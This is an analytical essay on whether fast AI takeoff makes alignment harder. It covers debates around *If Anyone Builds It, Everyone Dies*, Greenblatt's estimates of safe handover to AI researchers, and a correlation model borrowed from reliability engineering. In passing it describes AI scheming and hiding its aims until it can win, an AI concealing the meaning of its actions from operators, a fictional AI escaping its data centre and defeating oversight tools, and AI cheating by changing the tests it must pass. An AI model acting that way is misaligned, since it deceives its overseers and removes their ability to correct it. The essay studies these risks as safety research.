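One can also answer Pope using the two routes to fast takeoff that he allows. An AI system that chooses its own training data and builds on its own discoveries would gain knowledge without much correction from its developers, much as human culture grew too quickly for evolution to correct. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the debate, compares Soares's claim with the opposite claim that alignment generalises farther than capabilities. It traces part of the disagreement to how autonomous or supervised each side imagines the AI will be, and its conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

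Autonomy could therefore be a common cause of fast takeoff and alignment difficulty, even without a sudden jump in capability. If AI systems run most of their own research, progress will probably be faster, and people will understand less of it. Pope's contrast with evolution is convincing when developers closely supervise training, but less so as AI systems take over that work.

### Whether useful AI arrives before dangerous AI

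Many plans for alignment depend on AI doing much of the work. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, for example, is part of a series of essays on controlling the motivations and options of AI systems well enough to use their labour. Such plans require AI to become useful for alignment research before it becomes too dangerous to trust.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a human-level AI couldn't solve the alignment problem. They think only an AI smarter than humanity's geniuses could, and that nobody can trust such an AI until the problem has been solved.

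If AI becomes useful for alignment before it becomes dangerous, gradual progress leaves a period when it can help and can't yet do much harm. A sudden jump could remove that period by making the next system both useful and dangerous at once. But if AI becomes dangerous first, gradual progress would only lengthen the time when it is dangerous and can't yet help with alignment.

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* replies that each AI only needs to align a slightly more capable successor, which can then align the next, so no AI has to align something vastly smarter than itself. In the essay's example, developers have AI systems that can reliably do research tasks that would take a human expert 12 months, and they ask these systems to build one that can be trusted with 24-month tasks. Many copies of the old system could together check a single piece of the new one's work.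 They could also test it on forecasting problems from historical records, using answers that they have looked up and the new system hasn't.

A commenter objected that nobody knows how to check alignment research in this way. AI systems were still cheating on hour-long programming tasks, and there a programmer can at least detect automatically that a system has changed the tests it was supposed to pass. It is much harder to judge whether a change to an AI has made it more trustworthy or only better at avoiding oversight.

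Even if the checking worked, the plan would still require each successor to be only slightly more capable than the last, and a sudden jump would break that requirement. This is probably the clearest reason to expect a jump to make alignment harder, because it applies to a method that optimists are relying on and doesn't require evolution to be a good analogy.

The ladder might not be necessary if AI develops unevenly. *IABIED Paradigm Confusion and Overconfidence*, another response to the book, describes AI that is wildly superhuman at integrating large amounts of evidence but no better than humans in other ways. Researchers could use it to predict the results of different AI strategies. Its author is perhaps 75% confident that people already have the ideas they need to reach moderately superhuman AI safely, in which case better predictions and tools for inspecting AI systems might be most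 of what is missing. AI of this kind could arrive well before any jump in general ability, and would then fit the exception allowed by the commenter under Manheim's post, in which AI helps with alignment before the jump.

### Jumps with easy alignment, and smooth progress with hard alignment

A sudden jump in capability and hard alignment are distinct, because it is simple to describe a case where capability jumps and alignment is easy, or one where capability grows gradually and alignment is hard.

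Prosaic alignment would keep working after a jump only if a system's aims carried over to new conditions as well as its abilities do. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* gives some reason to think they might. Models trained to follow instructions in a narrow area, such as answering questions in English, also follow them in other languages and in programming. According to the essay, this is because the model already has the concept of following instructions from its earlier training, so it needs only a little more training to act on it. A jump in general ability could even improve a model's understanding of what people mean. This evidence doesn't cover the case that worries Soares, though, because none of these models could have gained much by disobeying.

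Yudkowsky has spent more time defending the combination of smooth progress and hard alignment. In 2021 he pointed out that physicists had an almost critical nuclear pile about an hour before they had the first critical one. He also imagined an AI that could hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators. It would do nothing suspicious, because they would catch it. An AI that was confident of hiding everything could act, so a very small change in ability could lead to a large change in behaviour.

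More recently, Yudkowsky has compared AI to a dragon that someone is raising in a city. However slowly the dragon grows, it will one day be strong enough to burn the city down, and whatever its owners learned while it was small has to work on the large dragon the first time. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence), which he published in May 2026, opens with a real example, the Viking 1 lander. No technician could reach the lander after its launch in 1975. Its engineers could still send it commands, but in 1982 they lost contact for good after new battery-charging software overwrote the data that aimed its antenna.

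Yudkowsky told the dragon story to Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Shlegeris's response appears in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, a post that collects such exchanges ("FOOM" is slang for an AI's explosive self-improvement). He argued that if progress is as gradual as in the story, it matters whether people could have seen the same problems in weaker systems by looking harder. Yudkowsky's case needs some crucial problems that they couldn't have seen. The post also quotes Christiano's complaint that Yudkowsky runs together two claims: that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, which Christiano accepts, and that they can't learn anything about it from earlier failures, which he rejects.

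Christiano's distinction seems right, and it matters most for deception. Gradual progress makes the step from the last safe test to the first dangerous use smaller. Developers can learn a lot from a weak AI that misbehaves openly, but if it behaves well because it knows it is still weak, they could watch it for years and learn very little. An AI that hid its aims until it could win would make alignment hard at any takeoff speed, so a forecaster who expects such deception should see a weaker link between sudden jumps and alignment difficulty than one who doesn't.

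### Does *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* need a fast takeoff?

This disagreement became public in September 2025, when the magazine *Asterisk* published *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier's review of the book. She argued that the authors had hardly defended fast takeoff, even though it was central to their belief that building superintelligence would almost inevitably kill everyone. Collier thought the book's claim that humanity "only gets one shot at the real test" made sense only if present AI is too different from superintelligence for us to learn anything from studying it. She wrote that we will have more than one shot if progress is continuous, even if it is also fairly fast.

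In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Max Harms, who works at MIRI, disagrees. He says one of the most useful things he learned from the book was that its core arguments don't depend on an intelligence explosion. He argues that, whatever the speed of takeoff, AI systems are alien and opaque, training gives them goals that nobody chose, and almost any goal makes power useful. He compares the "one shot" claim to deflecting an asteroid. Engineers have learned a great deal from earlier space missions that would help, but if the attempt fails, nobody is left to try again. On this view, current alignment research is relevant but insufficient.

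Collier and Harms were partly arguing about different claims. The version of Collier's review that Harms quotes said that the missing premise was an "intelligence explosion", and that everything else in the book depended on it. The current version says "fast takeoff" instead. It also notes that Yudkowsky responded to the earlier version by denying that his arguments depend on fast takeoff, and that Collier still disagrees. In the comments under Harms's reply, Collier conceded that her original wording had been inaccurate, but she maintained that the book needs "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AGI and earlier systems. Harms had mostly been answering a claim about self-improvement and speed rather than this claim about a jump.

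Both sides can cite the book's fictional takeover story. Harms says the authors deliberately chose an AI, called Sable, that can't improve itself much until after it has defeated humanity. Collier points out that Sable's developers leave it to think for sixteen hours overnight, and that the result is "a new sort of mind", which for the first time finds a plan to get out of the data centre. Another commenter answers that Sable's predecessors had already thought about avoiding retraining, and that the engineering advances behind Sable were no stranger than those between GPT-4 and GPT-5. A third notes that Sable also develops a new way of thinking that makes it more capable and defeats the tools for overseeing it. The story does seem to contain a jump, but that doesn't prove the argument needs one, since the authors could have written the story with an AI that improved more slowly.

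Some readers rejected the idea of a single decisive test. One commenter compared AI to successive generations of genetically enhanced humans, each a little more capable than the last. They might gradually take over most positions of power, with no "first superhuman" who had to be safe. AI developers could likewise release imperfect systems and fix what went wrong. The reply was that a gradual process can also pass a point of no return, possibly long before anyone notices.

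Collier and Harms ended up closer than they began. Collier said the book's case might be plausible without a discontinuity, but she couldn't see how it could be certain. Harms agreed that the book doesn't show that we will certainly die if we build superintelligence, though he still thought it made a good case for extreme danger. A jump therefore matters most to how confident one can be in the book's conclusion. Without one, developers have more chances to learn, and someone who is nearly sure they will fail has to explain why those chances won't help.

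Shlegeris's review *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025) says the main gap in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is its lack of explanation for why changes in the world before superintelligence arrives wouldn't affect the outcome. He is sympathetic to the claim that superintelligence built with present techniques, in a world like today's, would kill everyone. But the book's conclusion also requires either that the world will still look much like today's when superintelligence arrives, or that the differences won't matter. By then, powerful AI may have existed for years, and researchers may have much more experience of AI systems doing things they didn't intend. Shlegeris thinks Yudkowsky and Soares believe none of this will change the outcome, but he says the book hardly discusses it.

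If that is what they believe, they can infer little about how hard alignment is from takeoff speed. They expect it to be too hard after either a jump or years of gradual progress, so a slow takeoff should hardly reassure them. Collier and Shlegeris think gradual progress would give people a real chance to learn, so they have much more reason to treat a jump as bad news about alignment.

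## How much alignment work fits into a fast takeoff

In a fast takeoff, developers might have only a few weeks to learn from each new AI system. Suppose a team needs two months to study a new model, find out how its alignment fails and try a fix. The team could do this 24 times in a four-year takeoff, but only three times in a six-month takeoff.

A fast takeoff also shortens the period when time is most useful. According to *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, time during takeoff is worth more to safety researchers than time before it, because they can experiment on very powerful systems. Governments also need time during takeoff, because they tend to regulate in response to events and have to draft rules and agree on them.

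A fast takeoff may also mean that fewer people work on the problem. In *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work...*, Shlegeris (2022) argued that if takeoff is slow, many alignment problems will first appear in systems too weak to cause a catastrophe, and industry will do a lot of work on them. If takeoff is fast, he argued, the danger will never look much more obvious than it did in 2022, so the people who were already worried will do most of the research. Having less time and having fewer researchers multiply together, so a takeoff a quarter as long with half as many researchers leaves an eighth of the labour.

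Some outside attention has come early, however. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the game theorist Vincent Conitzer (2026) writes that after several hacking incidents nobody can deny that AI poses a significant cybersecurity risk. He also says that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, over companies "gambling with our lives", brought self-improving AI to wider public attention. Even a fast takeoff would now begin with more concern than Shlegeris assumed, though this helps alignment only if it leads to more research.

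### Counting labour instead of months

The argument so far assumes that people do the research. But one of the main reasons to expect a fast takeoff is that AI systems will take over AI research, and they could do alignment research too. Carlsmith is most frightened by scenarios in which AI speeds up capabilities work while alignment work still depends on humans, who are slow and scarce. If AI speeds up both, more alignment work also gets done in each month of takeoff.

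Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, therefore compares amounts of labour instead of lengths of time. He asks how much research it takes to raise AI from one level of capability to the next, and how much it takes to extend alignment from the first level to the second. If a company spends a fixed share s of its research labour on alignment and the rest on capabilities, then

alignment labour per step = capabilities labour per step × s / (1 − s).

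If alignment gets 5% of the labour, it gets one hour of work for every 19 that go into capabilities. The total amount of alignment work therefore depends on how much labour the next step in capability takes, not on how much calendar time it takes. Suppose the step takes 1.9 million years of AI labour, so that alignment gets 100,000. If the company makes its AI researchers twice as fast, it finishes the step in half the time, but alignment still gets 100,000 years of labour. If the step is easier than expected and takes only 190,000 years of labour, alignment gets 10,000. Outsiders would see a faster takeoff in both cases, but alignment loses labour only when the step is easier.

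In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a February 2026 follow-up, Greenblatt describes the extra work needed to keep AI trustworthy as a tax on each step. The tax might be negligible, or it might be ten times the work of improving capabilities. A company that spends 5% of its effort on alignment can do the extra work only if the tax is no more than about 5%. A tax of 100% would take half its effort, and a tenfold tax would take 91%.

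Greenblatt expects extra research labour, as opposed to extra computing power, to help alignment more than capabilities. If so, the alignment tax should fall as AI makes labour abundant while chips remain scarce. This is a guess, and companies may not accept even a lower tax. One critic of plans to use AI labour for alignment points out that AI companies already employ many human researchers but assign only a small minority of them to safety.

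### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt made his estimate in an online discussion in 2025. He had imagined a million AI systems each spending 100 years on alignment, and another commenter doubted that anyone could get so much work out of them without slowing AI development. Greenblatt replied with a rough calculation, assuming that a company spends 5% of its resources on reducing the risk of AI takeover, beyond any safety work that pays for itself commercially, and never raises this share or slows down for long.

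Greenblatt divided the problem at handover, when AI becomes capable enough for people to leave all safety work to it. He guessed that AI systems that are trustworthy at that point would solve alignment if they could do 20 serial years of work before AI improved by three standard deviations, and that AI would take over if they could not. On an IQ test, three standard deviations separate an average person from roughly the top one in 740. Serial years run one after another, and more than 100,000 copies work in parallel throughout, so the total is at least 2 million years of labour.

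At 40 times human speed, 20 years of work takes half a calendar year. Greenblatt thought there was about a 65% chance that AI would improve by three standard deviations sooner than that, which leaves about a 35% chance of success.

But the AI systems doing the work would also improve along the way. Greenblatt guessed that a gain of one standard deviation would help as much as tripling their speed, and a gain of two as much as a tenfold increase. Allowing for this, he cut his estimate of the time needed to about 0.05 years, or 18 days. He thought developers were much more likely to have that long, and put the chance of success at roughly 80%.

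The 18-day estimate depends on how the AI researchers' speed increases over the period. If they work at their original speed for the first third, three times that speed for the next third and ten times for the last, they need about 39 days. To get close to Greenblatt's figure, their speed has to rise smoothly to about 30 times the original by the end. About 70% of the work then falls in the last third of the period, so most of it comes from successors that humans never assessed directly. The estimate therefore relies heavily on each generation keeping the next one trustworthy.

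The amount of work needed is also very uncertain. A million AI systems working for 100 years would do 50 times as much as 100,000 working for 20. When the other commenter pointed this out, Greenblatt said the difference was within his margin of error. If alignment needs 100 serial years instead of 20, it would take about three months rather than 18 days. Greenblatt's odds on takeoff speed imply a chance of between 35% and 80% of having that long.

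In the introduction to *Ryan Greenblatt – Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*, a 2026 debate, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel considers whether AI could make six years' worth of progress within a year of reaching human level. He has been sceptical because he expects limited computing power and a shortage of data from human experts to slow progress. If he is right, Greenblatt's 65% is too high and developers will probably have more time for alignment work.

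### Getting as far as handover

Greenblatt was much less optimistic about reaching handover safely. He assumed that AI would be capable enough in late 2030, five years after he was writing, and that it would substantially speed up safety research in the last two of those years. Researchers would do about two and a half years' work in the fourth year and four years' work in the fifth. Including the first three years at the normal pace, they would do about nine and a half years' work in five.

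Even so, he put the chance of failure at about 70% by default. One danger is scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate. He thought AI capable enough for handover would be 40% likely to scheme if nobody tried to prevent it. Safety work might cut this to 25% if companies chose their projects as he expected, or 15% if they chose well. AI that isn't scheming could still lack the judgement for research that people can't easily check. He gave this a 60% chance by default and 20% with good choices.

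| | Default allocation | Ideal allocation |
|---|---|---|
| AI is scheming at handover | 25% | 15% |
| AI isn't scheming but isn't fit for the work | 60% | 20% |
| Greenblatt's overall chance of failure | about 70% | about 25% |

The default figures are consistent, since 0.75 × 0.4 gives a 30% chance of avoiding both problems. The ideal figures combine to a 32% chance of failure, a little higher than the 25% Greenblatt gave. He later added that the 60% was too pessimistic but didn't give a new figure. If it were 40%, the default chance of failure would be 55% instead of 70%.

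Multiplying the probabilities of success at the two stages gives a 24% chance of success by default (0.3 × 0.8) and 60% with ideal allocation (0.75 × 0.8). Even if success after handover were certain, the default chance would rise only to 30%. On these numbers, most of the danger comes before handover, while people still have to decide whether to trust the AI systems.

Greenblatt warned that his modelling was crude and that he was picking numbers to see how things worked out. He also thought the real situation was mostly more hopeful than the 70% suggests, because developers might slow down or succeed with some other plan. Another commenter noticed that Greenblatt had left out any correlation between takeoff speed and the amount of work alignment needs.

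In the 2026 follow-up, Redwood Research gives AI systems perhaps a better than 90% chance of managing the risks after a good handover, even with a lead of only about a month over outside threats such as rival developers. This doesn't show that the earlier 80% was too low, because the two estimates make different assumptions. In the newer one, the AI systems can decide when to advance capabilities and can gain more time, for instance by coordinating with rivals, whereas in the 2025 calculation the company keeps spending 95% of its resources on capabilities whatever the AI systems advise.

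### Research that has to happen in order

Adding more AI researchers won't help if each piece of work depends on the one before. Soares gives a simplified example in which alignment needs 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be divided among many people in pieces that take five years each. The other 100 are four pieces that can be done at the same time, but each takes 25 years however many people help. If AGI is 26 years away, researchers can finish. If it comes two years sooner, they can't, even if they get all 900 person-years of the other work done in exchange.

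Soares thinks theoretical work is especially hard to speed up by adding people. A researcher may need years alone to rebuild a field's basic concepts, as he thinks Einstein did for general relativity. Sometimes a field has to wait for a new generation that has learned the old ideas well enough to see past them. He expects a handful of years, at best, between early AGI and disaster, so the prospect of far more people working on alignment by then doesn't reassure him.

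AI could answer part of this objection by thinking faster. At 40 times human speed, an AI researcher would finish one of the 25-year pieces in seven and a half months. Greenblatt's estimate already allows for this, because he specifies both the serial years and the number of copies required. He acknowledges that returns might diminish sharply as copies are added, though he thinks very good coordination between AI systems could prevent this.

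But faster thinking doesn't shorten a training run. To an AI researcher working at 40 times human speed, a one-month run would feel like more than three years. If alignment needs ten such runs, each designed using the results of the last, it will take at least ten months. A long sequence of experiments might therefore be a harder limit than theory, which Soares worries about most. Theory is the kind of serial work that fast thinkers could speed up most, provided they are good at it and someone can tell whether they are right.

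It is also unclear whether AI would supply the new generation that Soares thinks a field sometimes needs. Developers can train a new model much faster than a university can train a physicist, but a model that learns from the same data as its predecessor, and from its predecessor's research, may inherit the same mistaken concepts.

### Whether the AI researchers are trustworthy

More labour helps only if the AI systems doing it are trying to help, so it again matters whether AI becomes dangerous before it becomes useful for alignment. One critic, who replied to Greenblatt and has written a series of essays against "muddling through", thinks an AI either has the right fundamental goal or is opposed to its developers, so making it somewhat friendlier doesn't make it safe to give it more power. On this view, by the time AI is capable enough for handover, people will have done perhaps 0.1% of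 the work of aligning superintelligence.

The critic is also about 70% confident that any AI workforce able to solve alignment could defeat humanity, regardless of how many copies share the work or how many years it takes. Even if alignment were only as hard as capabilities, a company that spent 95% of its effort on capabilities would end up with a powerful, unaligned AI.

Greenblatt agrees with some of this. He assumes that people lose if AI is scheming when they hand over to it, and he includes that risk in his estimate. But he doesn't think the first AI has to be perfectly aligned. Redwood Research hopes that if an AI is trustworthy and wise enough to make its successor more so, later generations will correct the remaining faults. Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like this is possible, but unsure how hard it would be to start the process.

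Carlsmith also aims for something less than an aligned superintelligence, namely AI that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts. This can't be harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, which would itself meet that description. It could be much easier, and then the AI could help with the remaining alignment work.

Carlsmith suggests three ways to get there despite the risk of scheming. The first AI systems that are capable enough might not scheme, especially if they resemble present models or do only limited, short-term tasks. Researchers might also find ways to detect and prevent scheming. The third option, which Carlsmith says should scare us, is to use AI systems that might be scheming, but only for work that researchers can check very thoroughly, and only until they can rule scheming out.

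Conitzer is sceptical of handing alignment research over to AI completely. Creating that AI would be the last alignment work people do themselves, and he doubts that they can do it well without a clearer idea of what might happen next. He calls relying on this approach a "Hail Mary", though he thinks it is better than nothing if AI self-improvement goes ahead anyway.

If the critic is right that partial alignment is useless, handing over will fail however long takeoff lasts. If Carlsmith or Greenblatt is right, time matters a lot, because people need it to find out whether they have an AI they can trust. Conitzer's objection is weaker against a plan that keeps people involved, but he also thinks the speed of self-improvement could make it hard to keep them involved.

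### Checking the results

Capabilities researchers can check their progress by training a model and testing whether its score has gone up. The equivalent test for alignment would be to see whether a powerful AI does serious harm when given the chance, which researchers can't do safely. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much that evidence shows.

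Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automating alignment research could lead to disaster even if none of the AIs doing it are scheming. Training on human approval teaches AI to produce work that looks right to reviewers, so the errors that remain will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. AI systems can also make mistakes that no human would think to look for. They produce so much research that reviewers may feel pressure to hurry, and that pressure is likely to grow as takeoff speeds up.

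Errors may also be correlated. Suppose ten papers each conclude that the next model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. But if all ten rely on the same assumption about how models behave, and that assumption has a 10% chance of being false, the chance is about 10%. AI researchers with the same training could share such an assumption without anyone noticing. More research would then make people more confident without making them much safer.

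Carlsmith replies that much alignment research is easier to check than this. Some of it has a score to improve, as capabilities research often does. Much of the rest resembles ordinary experimental science, which people have judged fairly well. He worries most about conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. He would automate the experimental work first and use it to develop better ways of checking the conceptual work. Companies also have commercial reasons to solve similar problems in fields such as biology, though he warns that the solutions might come too late in a fast takeoff.

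Some early evidence supports starting with the easier work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports that the best methods proposed by AI could outperform one-shot ideas from 28 experienced human researchers, but this was on failures that have measurable proxies.

A commenter gave Greenblatt another reason for optimism. The commenter argued that capabilities research gets better feedback today mainly because its researchers can study existing systems, while alignment researchers are waiting for future ones. By handover, many of those systems will exist. Greenblatt answered that scheming will still be hard to study, because a scheming AI tries not to get caught. The commenter said researchers can do a lot without a real schemer, for instance by instructing a model to act maliciously and testing whether their safeguards stop it.

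These replies make it plausible that AI can speed up much of alignment research. They are less convincing about the final judgement that the next model is safe. Bowkis and colleagues expect people to make that judgement by combining a great deal of related evidence, without an answer to check it against. Doing this slowly and carefully gives up some of the speed that AI provides, while leaving it to AI requires already trusting that AI.

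### When speed alone makes alignment harder

Redwood Research expects human checking to be the main bottleneck before handover. Suppose people need three months to decide whether an AI is trustworthy, and the AI must do work that would take a human 20 months. If it works 20 times as fast as a human, the process takes four months. If it works 500 times as fast, its part takes about a day, but the process still takes about three months. If AI will reach a dangerous level in two months, the process finishes too late at either speed.

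Before handover, a faster takeoff almost always makes it harder to finish alignment work in time. AI can take over some of the checking, but only as far as people have reason to trust it.

After a successful handover, the amount of alignment work that fits into a fast takeoff depends on why the takeoff is fast. If progress is fast because AI researchers are numerous and quick, they can speed up alignment work too, except for long training runs and anything that requires a response from governments or the public. If progress is fast because each improvement in capabilities takes very little research, there is less labour available for alignment between improvements, and quicker AI researchers can't make up for the shortfall if they speed up capabilities research by the same amount.

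A company can change how much labour alignment gets by reassigning its AI researchers. If it raises alignment's share of their labour from 5% to 50%, and progress in capabilities is proportional to the labour spent on it, takeoff takes about twice as long, but alignment gets 19 times as much labour for each step in capability. Moving labour to alignment could therefore matter much more than the extra time, though a company with close rivals may think it can't risk either.

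## Why a slow takeoff may go with hard alignment, and how that changes the odds

Greenblatt's estimate allowed for uncertainty about takeoff speed, but it fixed the work that alignment would need after handover at 20 serial years. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the 2025 takeoff scenario *AI 2027*, noticed that this left out a possible correlation between takeoff speed and alignment difficulty. He thought that slow takeoff and hard alignment should go together, whereas Soares's theory pairs hard alignment with sudden jumps. Lifland and Greenblatt's exchange took place in the comments on Raemon's *The title is reasonable* (2025), a post defending the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

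### A common cause in how research pays off

In Lifland's argument, takeoff is slow if AI researchers have to do a great deal of work for each gain in capability. Whatever makes their work so unproductive probably affects alignment researchers too, so alignment also needs more labour. If gains in capability take little work, takeoff is fast, and alignment should take less work as well.

Greenblatt restated this to check his understanding. As an example of such a cause, he suggested that small experiments and theory may not generalise well and that researchers may struggle to find a way around that. Lifland confirmed that this was what he meant, and added that many prosaic alignment methods seem to work well or badly for the same reasons as methods for improving capabilities.

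A researcher with an idea for making models more capable will usually try it on a small model before paying for a large training run, and a researcher with an idea for making models more honest can do the same. If results on small models predict results on large ones, both researchers can cheaply discard dozens of bad ideas. Otherwise, both have to experiment on large models, which slows capabilities research and alignment research alike.

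Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an alignment method that worked on small models but not on a large one. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using a much weaker model as its teacher, a stand-in for people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. On small models, the copies closed 97% of the gap between the weak teacher's performance and the best the strong model could do. Two human researchers had closed 23%. But when Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 in the company's production training system, it produced no statistically significant improvement.

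Anthropic tested only one idea at that scale, with a simple way of scoring it, and thinks the failure may reflect the limits of an early trial. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes a later experiment in which a fix designed by AI did improve an early version of a frontier model. Even if alignment methods fail to scale up, Lifland's argument holds only if capabilities research runs into the same trouble at the same time.

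If the returns to capability and alignment research rose and fell in exact proportion, takeoff speed would make no difference to whether alignment gets enough labour. Suppose, as before, that the next step in capability takes 1.9 million years of AI labour, and that alignment gets 100,000 years and needs 80,000. If all research is ten times less productive than expected, the step takes 19 million years of labour, and alignment gets 1 million and needs 800,000. If all research is ten times more productive, alignment gets 10,000 and needs 8,000. Alignment gets enough labour in all three cases, but it would fall short in all three if it had needed 120,000 years to begin with.

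### Reasons for a weaker correlation, or the opposite one

Greenblatt said he mostly agreed with Lifland and admitted that his own estimate didn't account for the correlation at all. But he also saw reasons to expect the opposite correlation. He thought alignment would be harder if intelligence has a small, simple core that people can find largely from first principles. Takeoff would probably also be fast in that case, because developers who had found the core might need little further research.

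In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) makes a detailed case for a fast takeoff with hard alignment. He expects a new kind of AI, more like the human brain, to do what large language models never will. His main evidence is the brain itself, whose design fits in a rather small genome and was enough, without modification, to invent farming, science and rockets. Byrnes guesses that once the new AI does anything impressive, it will take 0 to 30 person-years of research to reach superintelligence. By his account, the scenario in *AI 2027* takes millions. He also expects the new AI to be much harder to align than language models and more prone to scheming.

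By Byrnes's figures, alignment would get almost no labour during takeoff. If a company put 5% of its research labour into alignment, it would do about 1.6 person-years of alignment work alongside 30 person-years of capabilities research, compared with more than 50,000 alongside a million. So Byrnes wants people to do the alignment work long before anyone finds the new approach.

A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* doubted that a simple core would make takeoff so quick. The commenter argued that someone could explain much of how modern language models work in a 30-page guide, yet the models took many years of research to reach their present level. The commenter also thought developers might combine the new approach with language models, which would make takeoff slower and smoother. Byrnes accepts that simple ideas can take a long time to discover, as many elegant proofs have, but he claims that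 little work remains after the first impressive results. Language models are a fair counterexample, because they needed years of work after that point too.

Even without a simple core, alignment and capabilities research may share only some of their difficulties. For instance, AI that hides its aims makes alignment research harder, but not capabilities research. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that AI will speed up most areas of capabilities research tenfold before it does the same for safety research, because capabilities research has clearer feedback and depends more on engineering than on new insights. The forecast rests on about a week's thought and a model that the paper calls highly uncertain. But if it is right, capabilities could become much easier to improve while alignment remained difficult.

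In the discussion under Raemon's post, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah thought that safety research and capabilities research would mostly go wrong together. Greenblatt had supposed, for the sake of argument, a 10% chance that safety research goes badly off course while capabilities research continues, and a 10% chance of the reverse. Shah thought the combined 20% chance of exactly one going wrong was very high, unless the two problems differed in some important structural way.

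Shah's point matters because the danger is greatest when safety research fails and capabilities research doesn't. If each has a 10% chance of failing and the failures are independent, there is a 9% chance that only safety research fails. If the chances are still 10% each but there is an 8% chance that both fail, that chance falls to 2%.

Shared returns and a simple core could both be real, and they push the correlation in opposite directions. Which effect is stronger depends on what a forecaster is unsure about, since a common cause can create a correlation in a forecast only if the forecaster is uncertain about it. Someone who has ruled out a simple core, but doesn't know how well small experiments will generalise, should expect slow takeoff and hard alignment to go together. If they are instead confident about how well experiments will generalise but unsure whether there is a simple core,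 they should expect hard alignment to go with fast takeoff.

### Why the correlation makes probabilities more extreme

Lifland also claimed that accounting for a correlation between slow takeoff and hard alignment should make Greenblatt's probability of success more extreme, meaning further from 50%. A pessimist's best hope is a slow takeoff with easy alignment. The correlation makes that combination less likely, so the pessimist should become more pessimistic. It also makes a fast takeoff with hard alignment less likely, which is what an optimist worries about most, so the optimist should become more optimistic. Greenblatt said he didn't really understand why this would happen. Lifland's explanation was brief, and he admitted he was "glossing a bit", but a simple model supports his claim.

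Let L be the logarithm of the available labour and D the logarithm of the labour requirement. Logarithms are convenient here because forecasters may know these quantities only to within a factor of ten or so. Suppose that a forecaster's uncertainty about L and D follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that alignment succeeds if L is greater than D. The chance of success is then

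P = Φ(m / √(σL² + σD² − 2ρσLσD)).

Here m is the mean of L minus the mean of D, so it is positive if the forecaster expects enough labour and negative if they don't. The standard deviations σL and σD measure how uncertain the forecaster is about L and D. The correlation between L and D is ρ, which runs from −1 to 1. A positive ρ is a slow–hard correlation, because when research is unproductive, takeoff is slow and more alignment labour gets done. A negative ρ is a fast–hard correlation. Φ(x) is the chance that a normal variable with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 falls below x, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is about 84%.

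The formula comes from the gap between L and D, which has mean m and a standard deviation equal to the square root. If L and D tend to rise and fall together, the gap varies less, so it is more likely to have the sign the forecaster expected.

Engineers use the same approach to work out whether a structure will hold, with strength in place of available labour and load in place of the labour requirement. The slides *The Basic Reliability Problem* (2024) call the fraction inside Φ the reliability index. *Bivariate Lognormal Probability Distribution* (Thoimopoulos and Longinow, 1984) gives a procedure for when strength and load are correlated and their logarithms are normal. But *Assessing How the Dependence Structure Affects the Reliability Parameter* (Barbiero, 2017) notes that engineers usually assume the two are independent, even though they may test stronger prototypes in harsher conditions.

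This example uses base-ten logarithms and sets both standard deviations to 1, so each estimate is uncertain by about a factor of ten in either direction. An optimist's middle estimates might be 1 million person-years of labour available and 100,000 required, which makes m equal to 1. A pessimist might reverse the two estimates, which makes m equal to −1.

| Correlation | Optimist's chance of success (m = 1) | Pessimist's chance of success (m = −1) |
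|---|---|---|
| Slow–hard (ρ = 0.5) | 84% | 16% |
| None (ρ = 0) | 76% | 24% |
| Fast–hard (ρ = −0.5) | 72% | 28% |

These numbers are illustrations, not estimates, but they show the effect that Lifland described. A slow–hard correlation moves both forecasters further from 50%. (Someone who was at exactly 50% would stay there.)

If fast takeoff and hard alignment tend to occur together, the pessimist becomes less pessimistic, even though both are bad news. The pessimist thinks a good outcome requires both a slow takeoff and easy alignment, and if the chance of each stays the same, the correlation makes that combination more likely.

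The pattern also holds when Barbiero uses exponential distributions, which have a long tail on one side, instead of bell curves. If the average strength is three times the average load and the two are independent, a component has a 75% chance of holding. With one standard way of modelling dependence, the chance ranges from 72% at the most negative dependence the method allows to 84% at the most positive. If the averages are equal, the chance is 50% at every level of dependence in that range.

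It is less clear that Greenblatt's own estimate should change. He had left out both the correlation and uncertainty about the labour requirement, and Lifland's claim was only about adding the correlation once that uncertainty is included. In the illustration, an optimist who knew the requirement exactly would give an 84% chance of success. Making the requirement as uncertain as the available labour lowers this to 76%, and adding a correlation of 0.5 between slow takeoff and hard alignment brings it back to 84%.

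The same two steps would lower Greenblatt's 80% for the period after handover to 72% and then raise it back to 80%, so leaving both out may not have changed his estimate. His figure would be too high if the correlation were weaker and too low if it were stronger.

### How much worse is news of a fast takeoff?

Changing the sign of the correlation moves the optimist's estimate by only 12 percentage points, from 72% to 84%, but the sign matters much more once the forecaster learns something about takeoff.

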